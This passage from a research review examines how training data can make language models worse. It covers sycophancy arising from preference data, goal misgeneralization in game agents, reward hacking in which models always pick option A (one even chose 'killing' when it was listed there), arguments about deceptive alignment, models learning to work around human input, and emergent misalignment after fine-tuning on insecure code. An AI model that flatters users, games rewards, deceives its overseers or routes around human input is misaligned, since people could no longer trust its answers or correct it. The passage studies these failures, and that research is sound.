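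The second step matters because strict filtering removes hard questions. At the strictest setting, average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale, and results got worse. Filtering by consistency also removes mistakes that the weak model makes erratically but keeps those it makes all ten times, because they look like confident correct answers. The remaining errors are therefore predictable, which affects the crossover by favouring a model that predicts the rater.

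In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) instead tell the model about the rater's flaws. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. The model received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and $s$ for accepting one, where $s$ measured the rater's suggestibility and varied from 0.5 to 1.5. When $s$ was above 1, flattery earned more reward than accuracy. They stated in each prompt how suggestible the rater was, and in testing they described a rater with no suggestibility, a value outside the training range.

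The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after the same training without descriptions and 47.6% with randomly shuffled descriptions. The improvement was unreliable, as three of nine runs failed to learn the connection. In effect, the model still predicts its rater, and developers try to control which rater it predicts. To do this they have to describe the rater's errors, so the method helps little with errors nobody has noticed.

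A model can be trained on its own answers to be less sycophantic. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, asked a model each question without any opinion from the user, then trained it to give the same response when the user favoured a wrong answer. This reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller models, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. The method needs no correct labels, but it can only remove the influence of something in the prompt. A model that has learned a rater's mistaken belief would give the same wrong answer with or without the user's opinion, so the training would not correct it.

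### What human raters reward

Language models often learn from *preference data*, in which a rater compares two responses to the same prompt and chooses one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a *preference model* to predict these choices and then train the language model to produce responses that the preference model scores highly. If raters tend to choose responses that agree with the user, their choices contain a systematic error that a model can learn.

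Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this error in 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had used to train its assistants. They had GPT-4 rate the responses on 23 features, such as politeness and truthfulness, and estimated how much each feature affected the human choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of that choice. The human raters also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

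Such a small effect gives a complex rater-predictor little advantage. If agreement raises the chance of being chosen from 50% to 56%, a model that exploits this saves only about 0.010 bits per comparison. If the rater-predictor takes 10,000 extra bits to specify, it would need nearly a million comparisons to make up the difference. But "agree with the user" is a very simple rule. If adding it took only 100 bits, about 10,000 comparisons would be enough. A model could also keep answering honestly apart from a slight lean towards agreement, without replacing one solution with another. In that case sycophancy would resemble the word-overlap shortcut more than the human simulator.

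The preference model for Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023, had a similar weakness. When a user stated a misconception, it scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response scored higher 45% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues also measured sycophancy during Claude 2's reinforcement learning and found that two forms increased. The model gave warmer feedback on arguments that the user liked, and it repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. It already did both when this stage began, so earlier training must have contributed. How much it contributed remained unclear until developers released models with checkpoints from every stage and most of the training data.

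### Sycophancy from neutral-looking comparisons

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied one such model, the seven-billion-weight version of OLMo 3. Its developers first fine-tuned it on example answers. They then used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which raises the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one without a separate preference model. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

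The researchers asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" The model abandoned its correct answer in 12% of cases before DPO and 32% after it. The last training stage, which followed DPO, changed this rate little.

They also trained separate copies of the model on random samples of the preference data. Sycophancy rose smoothly with the number of comparisons, following a power law that closely resembled the one for how well the model learned the preferences. Matching the sycophancy of the released DPO checkpoint took at least 75,000 comparisons, less than a third of the full set. Larger samples presumably also meant more updates, so this result may reflect both dataset size and training length.

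The data contained almost no examples of the behavior. Only 4% of the comparisons had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 comparisons. Chosen responses endorsed the user's position slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one response accepted a false premise, it was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time. The comparisons therefore did not reward agreement the way Anthropic's human raters had.

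The cause seems to be the models that wrote the responses. In about half of the comparisons, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen response and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B on the same test. A model trained only on these comparisons had a sycophancy rate of 35%, while one trained with the chosen and rejected responses swapped had a rate of 0.6%. Across 15 such pairs of response-writing models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the trained model's rate.

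The trained model picked up a difference between two writers, even on topics unrelated to that difference. The signal was spread across so many comparisons that removing the 60,000 most suspicious ones had little effect. The model did not become a human simulator or fit a rater's mistaken judgments about agreement.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) confirmed that fewer than 1% of the comparisons look sycophantic. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy and penalised the model during DPO for using it to tell chosen from rejected responses. This kept sycophancy near its earlier level and preserved the improvement on other benchmarks. Lowering the learning rate reduced sycophancy only by making the model learn less from the preferences overall.

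### Which stage of training is responsible

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, reached a different conclusion. They tested OLMo 3 and two other open models at each stage of training, using three kinds of test:

- **Pushback:** the model answers a mathematical or medical question correctly, and the user disputes the answer.
- **Opinion:** the user describes their beliefs and asks which side of an argument the model supports. The questions come from a set that Ethan Perez and colleagues introduced in 2022.
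- **Social:** the user asks for personal advice, and the test measures how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids giving direct guidance or accepts the user's assumptions without question.

The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses after each stage:

| Test | Model | Pretraining | Example answers | Preferences | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
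| Pushback | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy mostly comes from pretraining and from fine-tuning on example answers. They note that the models' scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it, and at least 85% of their final scores.

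Those percentages overstate how much of the sycophancy on the opinion test was present before preference training, because a model that ignored the user's views would still score about 50%. OLMo 3 scored 29.6 points above that level before preference training and 43.5 points above it at the end. By this measure, only 68% of the final sycophancy was already present. Most of the remaining increase came from the last stage, after preference training.

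The clearest conflict with Blank and colleagues concerns how often OLMo 3 gives way under pushback. Blank and colleagues found that preference training raised the rate from 12% to 32%, while Yang and colleagues found a rise from 60.5% to 63.8%. Differences between the tests could explain this. Blank and colleagues used short challenges, mostly without any argument, and only questions easy enough for every model. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to detailed justifications and citations. A model that already gives way to most strong rebuttals has less room to get worse, so weaker resistance to mild pressure might barely show in their results. Giving both kinds of challenge on the same questions would test this explanation.

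Both studies found that Tülu 3 became somewhat less sycophantic under pushback during preference training. But when Blank and colleagues replaced its preference data with responses from the large and tiny Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. The effect of preference training therefore depends on the source of the responses, so a general claim about it is unlikely to hold for every model.

The evidence about earlier stages is also hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues found that example answers and comparisons activate an internal sycophancy direction to a similar degree on average, and OLMo 3 was trained on about 17 times as many example answers as comparisons. But data can activate this direction without causing sycophantic behavior. Models that had already gone through preference training also wrote many of the example answers, so some of the sycophancy may have originated in another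 model's preference data.

Training can also move different kinds of sycophancy in opposite directions. Compared with pretraining, fine-tuning on example answers lowered every model's sycophancy score under pushback but raised every score for opinions and social advice.

### Switch or drift

On present evidence, sycophancy grows smoothly with the number of comparisons. It also depends on how hard the user pushes, and no one has identified a point at which one way of answering replaces another. However, a rate of 32% is an average over 11,000 conversations, which could hide small switches. For each question, the model might switch from keeping its answer to giving in at a specific dataset size, much as common and rare classes crossed over separately in the label experiments.

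Students trained by weak supervisors come closer to showing a switch, because their accuracy first rises above the supervisor's and then falls back towards it. But we can't tell from the published averages whether a student changes its whole approach or learns its supervisor's errors a few at a time.

An experiment with planted errors could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could take questions with known answers and corrupt 5% of the labels in two ways. In one version, the rater always makes the same kind of mistake on one recognisable topic. In the other, the same number of errors is scattered at random. The researchers would train a few dozen copies of a small language model at each of many dataset sizes, keeping the number of updates fixed, and test them on new questions from the affected topic. Each test question would include a user's suggestion that differs from both the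 true answer and the rater's answer, so honesty, sycophancy and rater prediction would each produce a different answer.

If there is a switch, most copies should answer correctly when the dataset is small and give the rater's wrong answer when it is large. Near the boundary between these sizes, the copies should split into two groups. Reducing the planted errors from 5% to 1% should move the boundary to a dataset roughly 3.5 times as large, and random errors should produce no boundary. If there is only a drift, the copies should resemble one another at every size, and each should make the rater's mistake a little more often as the dataset grows.

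## Whether a switch can make a model's values worse

A model that has learned its raters' mistakes on one topic has a bad habit, and developers can correct those labels once they notice. A change in values would be more serious because it would affect how the model acts in many kinds of situations, including untested ones. The crossover formula allows such a change, but only for a particular combination of complexity and fit.

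### Values, habits and skills

Here a model's *values* are what it consistently pursues across different situations. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, define a persona, or character, in a similar way. A person may write formally at work and casually to friends while holding the same values. They measure a model's values with dilemmas in which two values conflict. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report them or hide them so that patients can still get the drug. A single answer reveals little, but a model that puts truthfulness first across many such dilemmas probably values it.

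*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes an agent's goals from its skills. An agent that lacks a skill does nothing sensible in a new environment. In *goal misgeneralization*, the agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal, for instance by avoiding obstacles on its way to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues consider this more dangerous because a competent agent can cause much worse outcomes than an incompetent one.

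"Worse" here means further from what the developers intended, whether or not those intentions are good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly calls a model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions.

### The argument and its opposite

The case that more data can worsen a model's values has four premises:

1. A better and a worse set of values can both do well in training.
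2. The two sets differ in complexity and in how well they fit the training data.
3. More data favours the set that fits better.
4. The worse values sometimes fit better, because the labels or rewards are flawed.

If all four hold, a model trained on enough flawed data ends up with the worse values. It *switches* to them only if the better values are also simpler. Otherwise training would favor the worse values from the start, and more data would only strengthen that effect.

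Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which the data specify the intended values perfectly but there isn't enough data. They expect aligned values to be complex, because such values may involve many rules, edge cases and subtle moral distinctions. If developers train a model on a constitution (a document setting out how it should behave) and thousands of pages of specifications, a rough heuristic that satisfies most of these requirements could be much simpler than values that satisfy all of them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that compressing a finished model to run on a phone usually sacrifices some performance for simplicity, which could make the problem worse.

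Elliott and colleagues give this danger a size. Call a policy safe if its average reward is within $\delta$ of the best possible. After $n$ episodes, a policy just outside that limit is still more probable than the best one if its local learning coefficient $\lambda$ is lower by more than

$$\delta\,\frac{n}{\log n}$$

With $\delta = 0.001$, the required difference in $\lambda$ is about 72 after a million episodes and about 620 after ten million. An unsafe policy therefore needs a larger advantage in simplicity to stay favored as data accumulate. One such policy might be to acquire resources or control, which help with many different tasks. Elliott and colleagues suggest that this single strategy could be simpler than a separate one for each environment, so a learner might adopt it even if it earned less reward.

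The two arguments make opposite assumptions about which values are simpler. Both could apply to the same model if it had three candidate solutions: a crude heuristic, the intended values, and a more complex version of those values that also reproduces the raters' errors. With more training data, the model could switch from the heuristic to the intended values, and later to the version with the errors. The digit experiment tested both kinds of switch, but in separate settings.

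For any two sets of values, the outcome for an idealised Bayesian learner depends on which is simpler and which fits better:

| | Better values fit better | Equal fit | Worse values fit better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Better values are simpler** | Better values at every dataset size | Better values, with growing confidence | Better values first, then worse |
| **Worse values are simpler** | Worse values first, then better | Worse values, with growing confidence | Worse values at every dataset size |

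More data causes a harmful switch in one of the six cases and a beneficial switch in another. In the other four, the order never changes. A developer who doesn't know which case applies cannot tell whether collecting more of the same data will help.

### A coin at the end of the level

Video-game agents provide the clearest evidence that an agent can do well in training with either of two goals. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

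Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in a larger share reduced it further. The levels had already varied widely in layout, but that variation did not separate the two goals.

A model can learn a proxy (a substitute goal that usually earns the same reward) even when the proxy doesn't earn exactly as much reward as the intended goal. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner. Heading for the corner was an imperfect way to find the cheese, but agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

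Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how many levels must separate the goals. They used three grid mazes and varied the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%:

| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy | Share needed with standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
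| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

They also prove why a small share may not be enough. Suppose the most an agent can earn in a level is 1, and 1% of levels separate the goals. An agent that always pursues the proxy then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training only gets within 0.01 of the best possible average, it can produce that agent. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how often it happens.

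If the crossover account applies, longer training should reduce the share of separating levels needed. Training for substantially longer helped only slightly in the dish maze. Changing the mix of levels worked better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a program that favoured levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible reward. Separating levels then came up more often, and a 1% share in the original mix was enough in the corner maze.

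*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both. Training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal elsewhere. Which goal an agent learns seems to follow regular patterns. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 new environments, and presents a method that fits their behavior well using only information about how they were trained.

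These experiments support the first premise but do not test the fourth. The reward was correct in every level, so levels that separated the goals always favoured the intended one.

### When the right answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a similar test for language models. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions in which option A was always correct, then used reinforcement learning to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on them. Every label was correct, and a model earned the same reward whether it solved the problem or simply chose A.

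On 135 new questions with shuffled options, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about chance. When trained on shuffled options instead, the same model got 67% right. Larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems rather than taking the shortcut of choosing A.

Some models still worked out the correct answer but then chose A. On a problem asking how much more one juice box cost than another, the three-billion-weight Qwen model correctly calculated a difference of \$2, which was option D, but answered A. An AI judge found such mismatches in 66% of that model's answers, compared with 6% after training on shuffled options. A stricter check of only the last number in the reasoning found them in 19%.

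Mishra and colleagues also asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. The 1.5-billion-weight model chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts when it was option A, but never when it was option B. By the definition used here, the model had a bad habit of choosing option A, which happened to produce a terrible answer, rather than a preference for killing. Mishra and colleagues warn against reading the result as evidence about values. A test that always put the harmful option first could not have distinguished the habit from a preference.

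They then trained the models for another 200 updates on shuffled options, which rewarded solving the problem more than choosing A. Many models recovered much of their accuracy on mathematics. But the 1.5-billion-weight model still chose killing 70% of the time when it was option A, and in two of its training runs it still chose A on about 84% of questions from other subjects. Training on data that separate two solutions in one domain may therefore leave a model using the old one in others.

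### Behaving well for other reasons

A developer can break the tie in CoinRun by moving the coin. A similar change to the training data would not work in the hypothetical case of *deceptive alignment*, where a model has its own goal and behaves well in training because it expects this to help it pursue that goal later. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues that such a model would do what its developers want in every training situation, including any new ones they add. More varied data would therefore not distinguish it from a model with good values.

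Hubinger compares three kinds of model that behave perfectly in training:

| Kind of model | Why it behaves well | What its weights must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | It has the intended goal | The whole intended goal |
| Corrigibly aligned | It aims to find out what people want and do it | A reliable way to identify what people want |
| Deceptively aligned | Good behavior serves another goal | Any simple long-term goal |

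On this view, the deceptive model is the simplest if the intended goal is complex, because a more complex goal adds to what the internally aligned model must specify but hardly affects the deceptive one. Deception would then belong in the table's equal-fit column, in the case where the worse values are simpler and more data only strengthens the preference for them. Hubinger measures the gap in bits, and thinks developers might overcome a gap of 10 bits fairly easily but that 10,000 bits could require fundamentally different training methods. In the compression account, a 10-bit gap would give odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of deception at any dataset size.

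One objection is that the deceptive model also has to know the intended goal, or it could not imitate a model that has it. Hubinger replies that the deceptive model can work out the goal from its general knowledge when needed, so its weights need not store a separate description. But an aligned model could use the same knowledge, with a short instruction to do whatever people turn out to want. Such a model is called corrigibly aligned, and Hubinger argues that its instruction is hard to get right. Similarly, a duckling that follows the first thing it sees usually follows its mother, but not if a person raised it. The disagreement depends on how many bits a reliable instruction would take, which nobody has measured.

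The two models may not fit the data equally well either. A deceptive model has to do extra reasoning to decide that good behavior serves its goal. If this used up computation that would otherwise improve its answers, the model with good values would fit better, and more data would favor it. Hubinger doubts that this matters much, because larger models, which can do more computation, generally perform better. The deceptive model could also fit better for part of training. While an aligned model's understanding of its goal is still slightly wrong, it makes mistakes that a deceptive model with the same knowledge would avoid. Gradient descent might then reach deception first because deception improves performance sooner.

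Hubinger's best guess is that training tends towards deception by default, but he says that the clean version of the story is "almost certainly false" and that real models will be a mixture. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton puts the probability below 1%, assuming that developers first pretrain a model on text and then train it to follow directions within ethical limits. Wheaton lists four properties that deception would require, starting with goal-directed behavior. Both estimates are judgments that aren't based on measurements of the complexity or fit of either kind of model.

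### Separate characters or adjustable traits

The crossover formula compares distinct solutions, and a model's values may not be organized that way. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a reason to think they might be. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that response, including in its other traits. If so, values would come in sets, one for each character, and a switch would occur when a different character became the most probable.

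*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) suggests that a model's character traits are more likely to drift than to switch. It identifies directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to these traits. Directions found early in pretraining could still be used to strengthen or weaken the same traits in the finished model, and later training mainly changed how strongly the model expressed them.

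A weaker version of the argument about flawed data can still hold despite this objection. Networks in the regression experiments blended two predictors, and the balance between them still shifted with training. Flawed data could likewise make a model's values gradually worse. In that case, there might be no crossover point for developers to look for and no dataset size below which the model is safe. Marks and colleagues are unsure how fully their account explains the behavior of AI assistants.

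### What pretraining makes easy to learn

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' concern depends on good values being complex, but pretraining could make them easy to learn. Human writing contains a lot about honesty, fairness and harm, so a pretrained model may need only a few more examples to adopt good values.

Minder and colleagues tested a stronger version of this idea by adding short first-person reflections to about 10% of pretraining documents. Another language model wrote the reflections, which commented on each text in line with a constitution. The reflections appeared throughout pretraining for some models and only in its final stage for others. Both groups trained on the same text and reflections, and received the same fine-tuning afterwards.

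Models that had the reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest in unfamiliar dilemmas, while the others favoured learning and creativity. They also chose the risky option less often than models with late reflections. The gap was about 4 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens and 19 points for a 3-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion. Model size and the amount of data both increased, so either could explain the larger gap. The benefit shrank when fine-tuning didn't connect the assistant to the character in the reflections.

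Pretraining can also make bad values easy to learn. When Marks and colleagues started a response for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about hiding its "secret goal", the model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example of a dangerous AI goal, and they think it very unlikely that the model's later training encouraged it. A model trained on many stories about treacherous machines may need few further examples to imitate one. Which values are simpler for a model then depends on its pretraining text, so we can't determine this from the intuition that human values are complicated.

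The timing result also challenges the premise that more data favours the better fit. A learner that depended only on its total data would have ended with the same values whether the reflections came early or late. Real training also depends on order, so a network might never reach the solution that the formula favours, as happened with the small network that stayed with the pentagon. Good values learned early might therefore resist later flawed data, and bad ones might survive later correction.

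By contrast, reflections in the final stage alone improved resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and worked better than reflections spread throughout pretraining. Early training may therefore matter more for how a model ranks its values than for whether it refuses harmful requests.

### Better labels

Careful labelling can weaken the premise that worse values sometimes fit better, though it only delays the crossover unless it removes every predictable error.

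Some errors are hard to remove because the raters can't see them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback learned to persuade people that their answers were right, without giving right answers more often. More feedback from the same raters would also reward this persuasion.

Many models in Mishra and colleagues' experiment learned to choose A even though every label was correct. A model can likewise learn a simpler set of worse values from correct labels if that set fits the data as well as better values do, or if there is too little data to outweigh its simplicity.

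Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a problem that better labels might not fix, because a model could learn undesirable behaviour from an accurate pattern in its data. As AI systems become more capable, their training data may increasingly show that human decisions are worse than theirs. A model could learn from this to work around human input without openly contradicting anyone. If working around people produced better results on its training tasks, it would fit the data better than deferring to them, and more data would favour it.

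No experiment has yet shown that more data of the same kind can, on its own, move a model from better values to worse ones. More data did make the digit networks lose a robust rule, and students trained by weak supervisors became less accurate as they learned their supervisors' mistakes. Neither result involved a goal that a model pursued across different situations. To test for a switch in such a goal, an experiment would need to train models with flawed rewards on many kinds of task, vary the amount of training data, and then test the models on new tasks where the intended goal and the rewarded one lead to different actions.

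## Fine-tuning that turns a model broadly harmful

The closest existing test of whether training data can change a language model's values is a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A copy fine-tuned on secure code did not. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

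The misalignment rate depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards for showing interesting behavior, but 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

Many other kinds of bad data have a similar effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports more misalignment from training on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance than from training on insecure code. A later benchmark, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), lists 41 datasets that researchers have reported as causing misalignment.

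The competition in these experiments is between two ways of learning to write flawed code. The original, well-behaved model was not a competing solution, since it did badly on that code. The experiments also do not show that more of the *same* data can worsen a model's values, because the fine-tuning introduced a new and worse kind of data.

### Misbehaving on one task or on many

A model can learn a narrow solution, writing insecure code and otherwise behaving as before, or a general one, misbehaving whatever the request. Both fit the fine-tuning data, just as the two bracket rules both fit their training data. The narrow solution plausibly takes more information to specify, because it needs a condition that confines the bad behavior to code.

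Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared the two solutions directly. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) summarises their work as showing that the narrow solution exists, but that training reaches it only with an added penalty for departing from the original model's outputs. The general solution is also more stable and more efficient. Similar properties decided earlier competitions. Efficient circuits won in the arithmetic networks, and a solution that tolerates small changes to its weights should have a low $\lambda$. But nobody has reported $\lambda$ for these two solutions.

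Wang and colleagues argue that the general solution is easy to learn because of what the model learned in pretraining. They found a direction in GPT-4o's internal activity that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning can therefore lower the loss on bad advice by strengthening a character the model already has, which also brings out the character's other traits. They also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning. A reward carries far less information than a full example answer, so general misbehavior must be easy to specify.

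Another hypothesis is that the fine-tuning method causes the broad misalignment. Researchers often train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, while leaving the original weights unchanged. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, suggests that an adapter may have too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it changes the model's personality instead. In tests with adapter sizes (ranks) from 2 to 512, misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50. If a shortage of capacity were the whole explanation, the smallest adapters should produce the most misalignment, unless they also failed to learn the task. Turner's team produced broad misalignment with an adapter of rank 1.

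The harmful behavior these models learn is also not fully general. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test question lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. Closer questions tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only told to act evil showed no such pattern. Changing only the format of the training data, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code, cut the effect by 52.5% on average.

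How far the bad behavior spreads depends more on the type of request than on its topic. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). A model trained to tutor badly in one topic also tutored badly in the others, but misbehaved less when asked for a critique.

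Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning damages the model's characters rather than replacing one with another. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), models fine-tuned on harmful data answered questionnaires while playing assigned roles. They chose extreme ratings more often than before fine-tuning, and their answers to the same question in the same role varied more. If values are what a model pursues consistently across situations, many of these models have acquired a broad but inconsistent tendency to misbehave rather than new values.

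### The task first, the harm later

The two solutions might also appear at different times. Schreiber and Goldstein took 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, and fine-tuned one copy of each on 5,400 examples of insecure code and a matching copy on secure code. They had each copy complete 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and an AI judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the copy trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the copy trained on secure code.

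Only two of the 12 models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, met this standard with both random seeds. Three more met it with one seed. In these seven runs, the models had learned most of the coding task before the harm appeared:

| Share of the task learned before significant harm | Model | Last harmless step (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 75.1% | Qwen3-235B (second seed) | 12 |
| 87.2% | Llama-3.1-70B | 28 |
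| 93.3% | DeepSeek-V3.1 (first seed) | 8 |
| 96.6% | Qwen3-235B (first seed) | 24 |
| 98.5% | DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 |
| 100% | DeepSeek-V3.1 (second seed) | 8 |
| 100% | Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 |

Stopping training at these points would keep at least 90% of the task performance in five of the seven cases, and 93% on average. If a company's fine-tuning service doesn't offer checkpoints, lowering the learning rate can also reduce misalignment. Cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

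The order of events fits a switch between the narrow solution and the general one. It resembles grokking, where the simpler solution also came late. Each model made one pass over the data, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of more examples from the effect of longer training. DeepSeek-V3.1 had been trained on about 1,000 examples by step 8.

"Harmless" in the table means only that the test detected no difference between the insecure copy and the secure one, which is a weaker standard than "safe". When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behavior, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version. Some of the general solution may already have been present at the supposedly safe checkpoint.

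Early stopping also failed on the same benchmark when the training data were reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning 38.6% of the task, and no checkpoint avoided misalignment while keeping 90% of task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to overlap between the training data and the test, because many of their test sentences concern safety and harm, which models learn about directly from the medical data. Results on a separate truthfulness test were more like those for code. Seven of the 12 models became less truthful, and early stopping at 90% of task performance prevented this in four of the six cases they analysed.

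The count of two in 12 does not show that most models are immune, because it comes from one kind of training data and one test. Larger models were more susceptible to insecure code, and both consistent cases had more than 200 billion weights. But Turner's team used bad medical advice and reached misalignment rates of 40% in models with only 14 billion weights.

### Disputed signs of a sudden change

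According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Turner's team also found that a rank-1 adapter learns the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. This sudden change inside the model would be good evidence of a switch if it reliably coincided with a change in behavior.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for the same change in Qwen2.5-14B. They fine-tuned it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and tracked the direction in which the adapter's weights moved. The model became misaligned, and the direction turned sharply around step 200 of the first phase. But the turn did not coincide with the rise in harmful answers, and it did not recur when they misaligned the model again. This shows that such a turn is not a dependable marker of misalignment, but it does not refute the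 original observation, because the study mainly covers one model and one dataset.

Rao and colleagues also questioned how easily further training can repair a misaligned model. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 120 examples of secure code had almost eliminated GPT-4o's misalignment. Rao and colleagues at first found that just 40 examples of safe financial advice greatly reduced misalignment, and that the model then resisted a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

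Correct content can help repair a misaligned model even when length is controlled. Epifano continued training a misaligned model on either corrected medical answers or general chat, with the same number of examples, updates and answer tokens. The corrections lowered the misalignment rate by 12.5 percentage points more than the chat did. Claims that a few dozen examples are enough for repair still need a control for length.

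Misalignment seemed to develop more gradually in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). In most runs, it rose steadily as the loss on the fine-tuning data fell. The researchers also tried several learning-rate schedules on Qwen2.5-32B to find a solution that fitted the risky financial advice without the broader harm. No schedule gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower loss, and the apparent differences between schedules shrank as the researchers tested more answers.

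That fits the view that training easily finds the general solution and rarely the narrow one. It seems to conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein's finthat models become harmful after they learn the task. But a model's loss can keep falling after it writes insecure code reliably, because it becomes more confident in its answers. If harm increases as the loss falls, it could still appear after the model has learned the task. Financial advice may also resemble medical advice, where models learned the task and became harmful at the same time.

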